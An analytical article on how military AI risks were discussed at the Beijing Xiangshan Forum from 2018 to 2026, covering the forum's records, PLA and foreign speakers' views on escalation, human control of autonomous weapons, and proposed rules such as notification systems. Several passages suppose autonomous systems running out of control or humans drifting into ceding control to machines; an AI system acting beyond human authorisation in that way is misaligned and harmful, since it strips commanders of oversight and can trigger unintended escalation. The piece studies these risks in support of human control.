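# Military AI risk discussions at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum

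## What the forum is and what records it leaves

The Beijing Xiangshan Forum (香山论坛) is a defence and security conference where officials, officers and scholars from China and abroad meet in Beijing in the autumn of most years. Chinese military researchers started it in 2006, and it has become China's main international defence conference. Since 2018 its programme has repeatedly included artificial intelligence (AI) in war. Much of the forum's interest to outsiders is that serving and retired officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, speak there in front of foreigners. *共护国际秩序,共促和平发展,多国代表齐聚北京香山论坛*, a report by Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes a foreign journalist who valued the forum as a place to reach PLA experts.

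### From round table to mass meeting

The first meeting was small, with 24 foreign delegates from 14 countries, according to PLA Daily (2018), the PLA's newspaper. Zhang (2019), in *Xiangshan forum helps smaller nations speak up*, quotes Senior Colonel Jiang Xinfeng, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), who put total attendance at around 60 and remembered the meeting as "more like a round-table discussion than a full forum".

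The first four forums were Track 2 meetings held every two years, according to the Vivekananda International Foundation's *The Trend of Confabulations*. Track 2 meetings are talks among scholars and others who do not negotiate for governments. In 2014 the organisers made the forum an annual Track 1.5 meeting, attended by both officials and scholars. *Notes from the Xianshang Forum*, an account of that year's meeting by the American think tank CSIS, presents the change as an attempt to emulate, and perhaps undermine, the Shangri-La Dialogue, an older defence conference in Singapore. "Beijing" was added to the forum's name in 2018, according to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes China and Russia (SCO, 2018).

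The forum has not met every year, although it is described as annual. The seventh forum met in 2016, the eighth in 2018 and the ninth in October 2019. International Intrigue's *What happened at Xiangshan this week?* describes the October 2023 forum as the first in-person one since before Covid. The 2024 forum was the eleventh, so any online events between 2019 and 2023 were not numbered as part of the series.

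PLA Daily counted more than 500 delegates in 2018. *9th Beijing Xiangshan Forum concludes* (2019), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives more than 1,300 people for 2019, and Xiao and colleagues give 1,800 for 2025. Science and Technology Daily's *第十三届北京香山论坛开幕* (2026), which reprints a defence ministry text, gives about 2,000 guests from more than 100 countries, regions and international organisations for the 13th forum, on 15-17 September 2026. Attendance has grown, but the exact increase is hard to determine because some totals cover only delegates while others add observers and scholars.

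Over 60 percent of participants come from the Global South, according to *Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Nimbalkar, 2026), an Indian analysis. Many Western governments have stayed away or sent small, low-level delegations, according to a Reuters report from the 2023 forum published in Hong Kong's The Standard. The rank of the American delegate has varied with US-China relations. The Pentagon sent a deputy assistant secretary in 2019 and 2024, its China country director in 2023, and only the defence attaché from the embassy in Beijing in 2025. A Chinese officer who talks about AI at the forum is therefore talking mostly to people whose armed forces do not compete with the PLA in AI.

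### Who runs it

The forum has two hosts, the China Association for Military Science and a think tank called the China Institute for International Strategic Studies. Zhang describes the association as part of the AMS, the PLA's highest research institute, and so does *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy*, an analysis of the 2019 forum from the American Jamestown Foundation.

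Sources disagree about the institute's affiliation. The Jamestown Foundation ties it to the foreign ministry, while Nimbalkar writes that both hosts have direct links to the PLA and the state. The disagreement may come from a mix-up of names, because the foreign ministry has its own think tank, the China Institute of International Studies, which the SCO named as the co-host in 2018.

The defence ministry's role is clearer than the institute's. According to CSIS, the 2014 forum met under the ministry's auspices, and China Daily (2015) credits the ministry's support with turning a gathering of 30 scholars into one of the largest security forums in the region. The ministry's spokesman announces the programme, and the defence minister usually gives the keynote speech.

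The AMS helps organise the forum and supplies many of its Chinese speakers. Lieutenant General He Lei, an AMS expert whom reporters seek out every year, has twice been the forum's secretary-general.

### Where AI comes up

Ministers speak in the plenary sessions. Guangming Online's *第十三届北京香山论坛将在北京国际会议中心举行* (2026), a bilingual ministry notice, lists four plenary and eight parallel sessions for the 2026 forum. No plenary had AI in its title. The ministry's summary of Defence Minister Dong Jun's keynote refers to AI only indirectly, in one phrase about stronger security governance in "emerging domains", a term that in Chinese official usage covers space and cyberspace as well as AI.

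The parallel sessions are panels and go into more detail. NATO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Conduct of Warfare* records the running order of one from 2018. It was scheduled for ninety minutes, with a moderator from the University of Leeds and five speakers, including NATO's deputy secretary general and a professor from China's National University of Defense Technology. The schedule allowed each speaker about a quarter of an hour and left little time for argument.

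In 2025 the organisers added public onstage conversations, which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) calls "High-end Dialogues". *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Feng and Shen, 2026) describes a session on AI governance held the day before the 2026 opening ceremony. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology moderated and put questions to two guests, a former secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and a retired general from the United Arab Emirates. Feng and Shen quote only the guests' answers.

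Scholars have their own sessions at the forum. On 17 September 2025 the organisers held a dialogue of Chinese and foreign experts. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2025), a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, recorded the event because its director spoke there. Young officers and scholars have met at the forum since 2016, according to Gong's PLA Daily report *为全球安全治理汇聚新活力* (2026). AI came up at their 2026 dialogue, although the theme was global security governance in general.

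Some exchanges take place in private. Delegations hold bilateral talks, and state media typically report little more than who met whom. Academic seminars also take place around the time of the forum. EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 9th Beijing Xiangshan Forum in Beijing* records that Lora Saalman, an American specialist on AI and nuclear risk, spoke at both the forum and a separate Beijing seminar on international security within one week in October 2019. In May 2026 the two hosts also convened a preparatory Navigator Meeting of about 120 people from more than 40 countries and international organisations. China Daily's *2026 Beijing Xiangshan Forum Navigator Meeting opens in Beijing* (2026) lists its topics but quotes no participant.

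AI first became a topic of the forum in 2018 (Yang 2018, *专家:人工智能造就全新作战模式 要准确把握趋势*). The list below covers the sessions since then with a known title or topic. Official titles are in quotation marks, and the other entries give the topic as the press described it.

| Date | Format | Title or topic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2018 | Parallel session | "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Conduct of Warfare" | NATO |
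| 20-22 October 2019 | Panel | Artificial intelligence and future warfare | Xinhua |
| 17 September 2025 | Expert dialogue | "AI Technology Development and Governance" | Center for Global AI Innovative Governance |
| 17 September 2025 | Seminar | Technological innovation and the evolution of warfare | Li (2025), in *Experts urge global cooperation on security tech and AI governance* |
| May 2026 | Navigator Meeting | Risk control in the military application of emerging technologies | China Daily |
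| 15 September 2026 | Public session | "Strengthening International AI Safety Governance" | Feng and Shen |
| 15-17 September 2026 | Parallel session | "Risks and Regulation of Military Applications of Emerging Technologies" | Guangming Online |

The two entries for 17 September 2025 may be one event under two names, since the Fudan centre's director, Chen Zhimin, appears in reports of both. The years 2023 and 2024 are missing because no title is known for either, which is only weak evidence that nobody discussed AI in those years.

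There are too few entries to be confident of a trend, but the titles from 2018 and 2019 are about how AI changes war, and all three from 2026 are about risk or governance. The last of these, the title of the 2026 parallel session, no longer mentions AI. It refers to "emerging technologies", a term broad enough that a panellist could spend the whole session on drones or cyberattacks.

### Four terms

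Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and operations. In Chinese military writing, it is the latest of three stages. Mechanization added engines and armour, informatization added sensors and networks, and intelligentization is meant to shift some judgment and decision-making to machines.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is not autonomous, however advanced it is. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for years, and in 2025 the talks spread to New York (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

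Human control is the requirement that people decide on the use of force. Almost everyone at the forum can endorse it because it leaves open how much involvement is enough and at which stage. If a commander approves a list of target types in the morning and a drone picks the actual targets in the afternoon, some would call that human control and others would not. The official Chinese wording is similarly loose. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, the Chinese government asks states to ensure human control of "relevant weapon systems" (相关武器系统), and the word "relevant" leaves room to dispute which systems are covered.

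Escalation is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict. A government can escalate on purpose, by ordering a larger strike, or by accident, for instance when a warning system misclassifies an exercise as an attack and the officers on duty have too little time to check. Most worries about AI and escalation concern accidents like this.

### What survives of the discussions

No full transcript of an AI session at the forum appears to be public for any year. The closest record is the prepared text of a 2018 speech by NATO's deputy secretary general, Rose Gottemoeller, which NATO published with the organisers' note on the session. The page has nothing from the two Chinese speakers on the panel and does not name the professor from the defence university. It also leaves out the questions, when speakers are most likely to depart from prepared remarks.

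The record of what Chinese participants said is mostly what Chinese state and military media chose to print. Gong's article on the 2026 young officers' dialogue is typical. It names six speakers, two AMS officers and four foreigners, and gives each a few sentences at most. One of the officers, Xie Siqiang, used the phrase "speed deficit" (速度赤字) for the lag of security governance behind technology. The article quotes the phrase but includes hardly any of his reasoning. It reports no disagreement among the speakers, though there may have been some. The PLA's own newspaper published these remarks by Xie, a serving officer, so they are unlikely to have offended anyone senior.

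Coverage of Saalman's 2019 visit shows how much editors matter. The EastWest Institute described her subject as the effect of AI on nuclear risk. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, headlined its story with the question of whether military AI would make war more acceptable. A Chinese military website highlighted her hope that China would offer proposals for global governance, and another military report that quoted her was about lasting peace in the Asia-Pacific.

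Foreign reporters also choose what to emphasize. Huang's Hong Kong story, *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more*, leads with a warning from Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general. The warning is useful because it is more pointed than most of what Chinese military media print, but it is only a couple of quoted sentences from a longer discussion. In other years, foreign coverage barely mentions AI. The 2023 Reuters report is about Taiwan, Russia and military contacts with Washington, as one would expect from a news agency that autumn.

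Participants sometimes write up what they heard, and their accounts can be fuller than anything in the press. Claudio Bertolotti, a member of the Italian delegation in 2018, summarised the second half of that year's AI session speaker by speaker in *Artificial Intelligence and the evolution of warfare*. The speakers he covers include an executive of the Chinese arms maker NORINCO and Indian, Pakistani and Russian panellists. His summary is one listener's paraphrase, though, and he may have heard the remarks he quotes through an interpreter.

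Later analysis explains why China holds the forum better than it records what people said there about AI. The Jamestown Foundation treats the 2019 forum as propaganda for foreign audiences and does not mention its AI panel. Nimbalkar sees a "seamless pipeline" from dialogue to Chinese policy but gives no example of a forum discussion that became policy. Nimbalkar also mistakes the May 2026 Navigator Meeting for the forum. RSIS's *The Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, by a participant in the 2018 young officers' seminar, is friendlier and calls the forum a place to understand Chinese views of new security problems. Analysts' views of the forum's purpose tend to determine how much weight they give to Chinese speakers' words, so it helps to know those views before relying on their conclusions.

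Translation adds a smaller distortion, as the session titles show. The Chinese title of the 2018 session (人工智能与战争形态演变) literally means "AI and the evolution of the form of war", a larger claim than the English "the conduct of warfare". In 2026 the official English uses "regulation" for 管控, which means "management and control". "Regulation" suggests binding rules to a foreign lawyer, but 管控 can also mean a hotline between commanders or an army's control of its own systems.

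The hardest problem is telling whose view a speaker is giving. The defence minister speaks for the government. A retired general such as Yao has more freedom, and a young researcher who uses a phrase of his own may be speaking for himself, for his institute or to test a line on foreigners for his superiors. Close agreement with official texts suggests a state position, and a departure from them at least hints at a personal view. Informal remarks don't reliably show a speaker's own view either. In *【一线观察】记者现场感受北京香山论坛越来越大的影响力*, Guo watched He Lei answer one reporter after another in the conference hall in 2025 and found him frank, but He Lei also told the reporters that he thought the job was to tell the stories of China, its armed forces and the forum well.

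## What Chinese military speakers said about escalation and human control

The most enthusiastic Chinese remarks about military AI at the forum date from 2018. Gregory Allen, an American analyst, made four trips to China in the second half of that year. He recounts two speeches in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

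On 24 October 2018 Major General Ding Xiangrong said the PLA's goal was to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers" by using a military revolution built on information technology and "intelligent technology". Ding was deputy director of the general office of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

Zeng Yi, a senior executive of the arms maker NORINCO, went much further the next day, telling the forum, "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting." He expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025 and called the growing military use of AI "inevitable". He also expected AI to take over some of the work of commanders. He compared mechanized equipment to the body's hand and said AI systems would be like its brain in future wars. He said an "AI cluster" might come to dominate the command structure in place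 of humans. According to Allen, Zeng did not elaborate.

Zeng's company sells weapons, so it benefits from a forecast that everyone will soon use autonomous ones. Ding is more cautious and talks about catching up with stronger armed forces. In the passages Allen quotes, neither man mentions what happens when such a system makes an error.

### Fewer casualties, easier wars

At the October 2019 forum Yao Yunzhu drew a warning from much the same picture of machines fighting in place of people. Yao, a retired major general, directed the AMS centre on defence relations between China and America. Her argument has four steps:

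1. Robots or other machines replace soldiers in combat.
2. Fewer people die.
3. War becomes more acceptable.
4. War becomes easier.

Huang reports Yao as concluding that AI makes conflicts more likely. Yao's quoted words, "in the same way it also makes war easier", are a little weaker, because war can become easier without becoming more likely, though Yao probably meant both.

Using machines reduces deaths mainly for the side that owns them, and only while the enemy cannot reach its people in some other way, such as by firing missiles at its bases. It may not reduce deaths for an opponent without robots or for civilians who live where the robots fight. The step from fewer deaths to acceptance of war assumes that governments hold back partly because they fear losing their own soldiers. That is plausible, but Yao is not quoted giving an example. The last step assumes that nothing else holds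 governments back, but one that no longer worries about losing soldiers may still worry about the financial cost, defeat, or nuclear retaliation.

A government that loses a drone can let the incident pass more easily than if it had lost a crewed aircraft, because it has no dead pilot to avenge. Unmanned weapons could therefore make small uses of force more common but each one less likely to escalate. Yao's argument addresses only the first effect, so it is a good reason to expect more frequent use of force but a weaker reason to expect more large wars.

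A Chinese official had made a similar argument to Allen in a private meeting in 2018, saying that AI "will lower the threshold of military action" because attackers would risk fewer casualties. Other officials told Allen they worried about misperception and unintended escalation, since no well-defined norms existed for using such systems. Yao had described governments deliberately choosing war with machines that work as designed, whereas unintended escalation requires a mistake. Unintended escalation became the main theme of the Chinese remarks in 2026.

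### The speed deficit

Xie Siqiang, an associate research fellow at the AMS's War Studies Institute, spoke about the "speed deficit" (速度赤字) at the young officers' and scholars' dialogue on 15 September 2026. Guangming Online reported his reasoning in much more detail than PLA Daily did. Xie argued that technology is changing faster and its risks are spreading faster, while negotiations over international rules and human understanding move more slowly. He said a risk can spread in seconds or milliseconds, but rules often take years to negotiate, sometimes more than a decade, so the response comes after the risk has spread and nobody governs it in the meantime. Xie compared this to using a 20th-century framework for 21st-century technology.

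Computers do act in milliseconds, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have been slow. But he is comparing the few milliseconds that one event takes with the several years needed to write a rule that covers every later event. Arms control treaties also took far longer to negotiate than the half hour or so a ballistic missile can take to cross an ocean. They were still worth having, because governments agreed to them before anyone launched a missile.

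Xie's conclusion needs a different premise, that the technology changes so much during a negotiation that the finished rules no longer fit it. This may well be true of a rule that lists particular sensors or types of software, but it is less obviously true of a rule that a person must approve each strike, which would mean the same thing whatever the software. In the reported speech, Xie assumes this premise without arguing for it.

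Speed also matters when an officer has only seconds to judge whether a warning is real. A rule against automatic retaliation, or a compulsory pause before a commander acts on a machine's assessment, might give that officer more time, which faster diplomacy would not. Xie is not reported to have proposed either measure.

He proposed a structure with fast and slow layers. Track 2 dialogues and specialist think tanks would first explore the issues and build agreement, which governments would then use as the basis for negotiating formal rules. He added that speed is not good in itself, because a fast process that shuts countries out and lets the winner take all would create new disorder. The plan might save governments some time by giving them a draft to start from, but it would leave the slowest part, the negotiation between governments, largely unchanged. His academy helps run the Xiangshan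 Forum, so it has an interest in a plan that gives such forums an important role.

In a signed PLA Daily article published on the morning of the same day, Xie named two more routes to escalation. He wrote that biased data may amplify strategic misjudgment and that autonomous systems that run out of control may cause a conflict to escalate. He gave each route half a sentence and did not explain the steps involved. For example, a warning system trained mostly on records of one country's most aggressive behaviour might rate a routine deployment by that country as preparation for an attack. A commander who believed the rating might then move forces forward, and the other side might see the movement and respond in kind. Biased data would explain only the false rating, because the escalation would also depend on people who trust the system and have no other way to check it, and on an opponent who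 is just as nervous.

After the dialogue, Xie told Guangming Online's reporter that deepfakes were creating a new "fog of war", in which neither the warring parties nor outside observers could easily see what was happening on the battlefield. He did not connect this to data bias, but if he is right, a commander who doubts the machine and checks a second source may find a forged one. This makes it more believable that a false rating could lead to a clash. Xie saw deepfakes as one more reason for countries to agree on governance.

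On misjudgment, he said that trust formed between young people could keep a channel open in a crisis decades later, when today's young participants make the decisions. He compared these contacts to capillaries in international relations. A phone call between two officers who know each other takes minutes, which is fast enough to matter in many crises but not in an exchange between machines that is over in seconds.

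### Ceding control and giving it away

In the same speech, Xie said that drones in some conflicts already have authority to search for targets and strike them on their own. He warned that if people leave the trigger to machines, algorithms and code may join humans in deciding on war and peace.

Xie is not reported to have named a conflict or a type of drone, so it is hard to check how much autonomy he had in mind. Linking a drone's mistake to war and peace is a larger leap. A drone that hits the wrong truck in the middle of a war has made a tactical mistake, perhaps a terrible one, but the war had already begun. For the mistake to decide between war and peace, the drone would have to be operating where the two sides are not yet fighting, such as near a disputed island, and the other side would have to believe the strike was ordered deliberately. Xie's warning is strongest for peacetime patrols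 and standoffs and rather weak for most of the fighting in which armies now use such drones.

Shang Shimin, an AMS researcher, said at the parallel sessions on 16 September 2026 that humanity is unknowingly ceding control of technology (人类正不自觉地让渡技术控制权). PLA Daily's report places the remark directly after two dangers that several experts had raised: AI hallucinations that lead to misjudged information, and autonomous decisions that raise the risk of war. The report includes no argument from Shang and does not make clear which of three sessions the remark comes from.

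Still, "unknowingly" describes a different process from Xie's example, in which somebody decides to give a drone permission to strike. In Shang's sentence, nobody makes such a decision. An officer might keep the formal power to reject a machine's recommendations, find that they are usually right, and after a few months approve everything without looking. An army could prevent what Xie describes by withholding permission, but that would not stop the drift Shang describes, because the officer's permission is still required at every step. The army would have to monitor what officers do, for example by counting how often they overrule the system and measuring how long they take to decide.

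Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao moderated the 2026 public session on AI governance. He called there on countries to meet their obligations, cooperate more closely and "strengthen the accountability of human agents" (强化人类主体问责), according to China.com.cn, a state news site. He also said that the central problem was how to set limits on the technology's development and secure a minimum of safety. His remarks were about AI in general and were not specific to military uses.

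A person can also be accountable for a weapon while having very little control over it. A navy could make a captain answer for everything an autonomous weapon does after launch, even if nobody on the ship sees the target before the weapon hits it. The captain would then have a strong reason to launch with care, but the rule would apply after the strike and wouldn't give anyone the means to call the weapon back. If Zhu meant that a person must be able to intervene, he did not say so in the published remarks.

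The PLA Daily report attributes the demand for human control to unnamed participating experts. They wanted countries to prevent a "rules vacuum" and keep "the weapon systems concerned" (有关武器系统) under human control at all times. This is almost word for word what the Chinese government told the United Nations in 2025, including the loose qualifier "concerned". Xie's article also says that participants at earlier forums had agreed on human control. Of the Chinese remarks on control, the unattributed ones are closest to official policy, while Shang's and Xie's are more alarmed in tone.

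### Missing rules and who should write them

Zhao Haitao, head of the AMS's military law institute, chaired the session on military uses of emerging technologies, which lasted nearly four hours on the afternoon of 16 September 2026. Xinhua reports that he opened by describing a contradiction between the rapid development of AI and unmanned systems and the many gaps in the measures to control them. This is a real admission for a PLA legal expert to make in front of foreigners, but it is a general one. Xinhua's summary does not list the gaps or specify whether they are in treaties, national law or the procedures of armed forces, including China's.

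The best-argued account of why rules are hard to make came from a civilian, Guo Xiaobing, who directs arms control research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank. Guo said nuclear arms control has fairly mature treaties and verification methods. In newer fields, Guo said, the technology moves quickly, has both civilian and military uses, and involves many kinds of actors, so rules come late and compliance is hard to check.

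Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but they cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether it waits for a person's approval before it fires, and a software update could remove that step overnight. You Guangrong, an AMS research fellow, had described part of this difficulty at the 2025 seminar on technology and warfare. Li reports him saying that unmanned and AI-powered equipment blurs the line between military and non-military uses. Guo's argument is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty, because a government may not give up a weapon if it can't tell whether its rivals have. The published remarks contain no answer to this problem.

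Zhao Weibin, a researcher at the forum's secretariat, complained that space and cyberspace had too much soft law and lacked hard law (软法过剩、硬法空白). Soft law means declarations and principles that states may ignore without breaking an obligation, and hard law means binding treaties. She said space law had not advanced since the 1960s and 1970s and cyberspace still had no widely accepted binding rules. PLA Daily adds that several experts saw the same problem in emerging fields generally.

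The phrase fits cyberspace better than space, which has binding treaties, though they are old. It fits military AI only partly, because the general law of armed conflict already binds an army that uses autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically covers autonomy. Zhao Weibin also insisted that "discriminatory" or exclusive rules must never replace widely accepted norms, and that all countries should write the rules together. Binding law is compatible with seeking every country's consent, but seeking that consent makes the law slower to achieve. The same difficulty applies to Xie's complaint about slow negotiations.

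Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice-president of the AMS, wanted the United Nations to write restrictions on the use of AI in war, according to Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. Cheung does not specify the restrictions and relies on a Chinese news item of 13 September 2024. He Lei spoke at the forum that day, but on relations with the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US must strengthen risk management* (2024). His remark about AI was probably connected with the forum, though the matching dates do not confirm this.

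Defence Minister Dong Jun, the most senior speaker on the subject, gave the keynote on 16 September 2026. He named AI, though official summaries mention only "emerging domains". The fullest wording is in *中国防长出席2026年香山论坛* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). Dong warned of military misuse in new fields and of risks that spread across boundaries. He proposed that countries discuss holding security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea, with work on assessing risks, sharing experience and making rules. Some sentences in Sputnik's text are garbled, as if software had transcribed them, but the Chinese outlet Knews gives the line about AI in nearly the same words.

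The proposal was a small part of Dong's speech. Feng and Li (2026), in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security*, list six priorities that he set out, none of them about technology. The proposal is also modest, since discussing whether to hold a dialogue is well short of negotiating a treaty. The reported text does not mention human control of weapons. Dong's statement was the most authoritative Chinese statement at the forum, but it committed the PLA to less than any of the others did.

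The word "misuse" (滥用) suggests that the danger lies in who has the technology and what they do with it. Much of the Chinese discussion in 2026 focused on this danger. PLA Daily reports that speakers repeatedly raised a lack of equality and the danger that a few countries would use their technical lead to seek absolute military superiority. A rule against seeking superiority would mostly constrain the country that is ahead, while a rule about human control would constrain every army that has autonomous weapons, including the PLA. Chinese speakers tended to mention both together, and it is unclear which they would accept if they could have only one.

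### From 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Zeng looked forward to autonomous weapons by 2025. In 2026 Xie warned the same forum that drones with authority to strike on their own had arrived. The language about rules also changed. By 2025 Song Haitao, the civilian dean of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, was calling the governance of military AI a "fundamental consensus", and experts at that year's forum were already saying that governance lagged behind the technology (Jiang, 2025, *Experts call for cooperation on tech upgrades*). Xie later called this lag a "speed deficit".

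It is harder to say how far Chinese military opinion moved. The speakers had different jobs, such as weapons executive and head of a military law institute, which would affect what they talked about. An American visitor chose the quotations from 2018, while Chinese state media chose nearly all of those from 2026. Officials were also already telling Allen about unintended escalation in 2018, so the concern is older than the change in tone suggests. None of the speakers quoted from 2026 said that the PLA should build fewer autonomous weapons or build them more slowly. Allen commented on the earlier period that governments often lament an arms race while taking part in it, and that this does not prove they are insincere.

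The Chinese speakers quoted from the forum also did not specify what human control means in practice, including who must approve a strike, at what stage, and with how much time to decide. If a ship launches twenty drones to search for enemy vessels, for example, the person approving the attack could be the captain, a fleet commander on shore or a junior operator at a screen. That person could approve attacks on any vessel of a certain type before launch, or approve each attack separately once a drone has found a vessel. They could have ten minutes to look at the image or five seconds. Some speakers may have specified these details in private, since Xie's article mentions closed academic seminars among the 2026 events that would take up AI.

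## What foreign participants said and what the foreign press reported

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose role under the Geneva Conventions is to safeguard the laws of war, has been more specific about human control than any Chinese speaker quoted from the forum. Its vice-presidents spoke about autonomous weapons there in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and two of the speeches are public in full.

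### Binding limits

In an October 2023 keynote, Gilles Carbonnier said the question was whether states and armed forces want to "surrender life-and-death decisions to algorithms" (Carbonnier 2023, *The critical importance of neutrality*). He returned on 19 September 2025 with a legal argument, recorded in the ICRC's text of the speech. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh civilian harm against military gain and take precautions. Carbonnier said an element of human control is critical both for making these judgments and for holding someone accountable afterwards. He asked for a legally binding instrument with specific prohibitions and restrictions.

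Jürg Lauber spoke for the ICRC on 17 September 2026 in a plenary session on Asia-Pacific security. The Reuters report *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) quotes him on "the need to preserve human judgment and control over the use of force". Lauber also mentioned some benefits of AI and said that cheap drones were stretching and blurring front lines.

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. It would allow the rest but limit their types of targets, the area and length of time in which they operate, the situations in which armies use them and the scale of use. Presumably, a ship's autonomous defence against incoming missiles would stay legal, but a drone that targets soldiers would be banned.

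The ICRC's main reason is that someone who launches an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will hit, or when and where. Limits on area and time reduce that uncertainty. A commander who lets a weapon attack only radar vehicles, in one valley, for one hour, has a fair idea of what could happen. None of the listed limits requires a person to approve each strike, so people would exercise much of their control before launch.

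The ICRC's preferred precedent is the ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed before the weapons were widely used. The example is encouraging but not a close parallel, because the ICRC itself writes that autonomous weapons already exist and are spreading fast, and armies that already rely on a weapon have more to lose from a ban.

In August 2026 the ICRC and the United Nations renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions, warning that "the risks have intensified", according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). The ICRC also welcomed the draft by government experts in Geneva, and wrote in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft captured much of their discussions. The ICRC wanted governments to launch treaty negotiations at a review conference in November 2026.

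The ICRC has tried to present its position as close to China's. Davison (2023), in *AI's use deserves a humanitarian view*, made the organisation's case in China Daily before the 2023 forum. The ICRC's own version, *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, draws a parallel with China's division of autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. The parallel is real but limited, since a government could accept the division and put almost nothing in the "unacceptable" group. Davison also worried that AI might direct decisions on nuclear weapons. He was due to join a forum discussion on the international security governance of AI, so that subject was on the programme in 2023 too.

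In an article of 15 September 2026, the Chinese officer Xie Siqiang wrote that Carbonnier had called for a binding international "mechanism" (机制) on AI and other frontier technologies, to keep lethal autonomous weapons under effective human control. If Xie was referring to the 2025 speech, he kept the word "binding" but left out the prohibitions. A "mechanism" could be a treaty or a regular meeting.

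### Notices instead of a ban

Vladimir Norov, a former foreign minister of Uzbekistan who chairs a Central Asian AI association, was a guest at the public session on AI governance on 15 September 2026. He called a complete ban on military AI unrealistic, China.com.cn reports. But he also said that autonomous weapons, drones that identify targets by themselves and AI hallucinations could easily cause military misjudgment, and that humans must always keep effective control. His position is compatible with the ICRC's, which would leave most military AI legal.

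Norov proposed a system of notices about high-risk military AI, modelled on nuclear controls, with channels between governments, technology companies and research institutes. He is not reported to have named a particular nuclear agreement. Possible models include the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon, and their 1988 agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of a strategic missile launch, with the date, launch area and area of impact.

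Notices about AI could take several forms:

- **Before an exercise:** the dates, the area, the number of drones, and whether they carry live weapons or can attack without approval.
- **During a deployment:** the area that an autonomous system guards, how close a ship or aircraft may come, and which radio channel reaches a person.
- **After an error:** a message that nobody ordered the strike, with the steps taken to stop another one.
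- **After the discovery of a flaw:** a warning from a developer that a widely used program mistakes one kind of object for another.

The nuclear comparison works best for notices about exercises and is weaker for notices about software. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, so other governments would soon catch a false notice. Those governments cannot see whether a drone needs permission to fire, which is the verification problem that Guo Xiaobing described at the same forum. A launch is also a single, recognisable event, whereas engineers may update a drone's software every week, and governments would have to agree on which updates count as "high-risk".

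Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. A missile notice reveals little about how to stop the missile, but an enemy who learned from a notice that a program confuses buses with missile launchers would know how to fool it. Governments would probably keep such flaws secret. Also, only nine states have nuclear weapons, while far more armies, companies and armed groups can obtain drones.

If a government sends a notice that its machine attacked in error, the other side might not believe it, because a government that attacked on purpose could also blame the machine. The notice would help most if the two sides already had a record of honest notices about smaller incidents.

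A deployment notice looks more promising, because the sender wants others to believe it and stay away. Norov's idea could therefore start with these notices, without waiting for inspectors. But they would not limit the weapons themselves, so two governments could exchange accurate notices and still build as many weapons as they liked.

Ahmed Saeed, president of Pakistan's National Institute of Maritime Affairs, had made a similar point in 2025. Li quotes him as saying that nobody can stop technological innovation but people can make it safe. Saeed added that China's forces were inherently non-aggressive. Shekhar Kumar Sinha of the India Foundation said that no country could handle AI alone.

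### Less time to decide

Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, told the 2026 forum that new technology was "compressing the strategic timeline". According to Chu, he said that AI speeds up decisions and that false information can break public trust before a government can respond.

These two pressures can make each other worse. Suppose a forged video shows a missile hitting a city, and crowds demand retaliation while officers are still checking whether anything happened. Their warning software may have given them an answer within seconds, and a leader who then waits an hour looks weak. Xie's point about deepfakes concerned what people can see of a battlefield. Ali's point adds that public anger can shorten the time a government feels it has to respond.

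When faster analysis delivers an assessment in one minute instead of ten, an officer has nine more minutes to check it. But that time disappears if the opponent's forces have also become faster, or if superiors expect an answer as soon as the machine produces one. An army can address superiors' expectations on its own, but slowing the opponent would take an agreement. Ali is not quoted as proposing either step.

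Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, said the pressing question was how to build an international order, not who would be most powerful. Chu also says Bangladeshi, Malaysian and Laotian representatives were worried about AI, but does not quote them.

### Access, dependence and enforcement

Many foreign speakers in Beijing came from countries that buy military technology or go without it. Norov said AI must not become an exclusive club for a few states. He wanted leading countries to be more open about their technology and to control risks that cross borders. He also wanted developing countries to receive infrastructure, training and expertise.

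Obaid Al Ketbi, a retired general and former assistant foreign minister from the United Arab Emirates, said at the session on emerging technologies that smaller Middle Eastern states hoped to use new defence technology to protect their territory but feared becoming dependent on others for it, Xinhua reports. The fear is reasonable, because a country that imports autonomous drones may need the seller for every software update. It may also be unable to inspect how the drones choose targets, so its officers could approve each strike without knowing why the system had recommended it.

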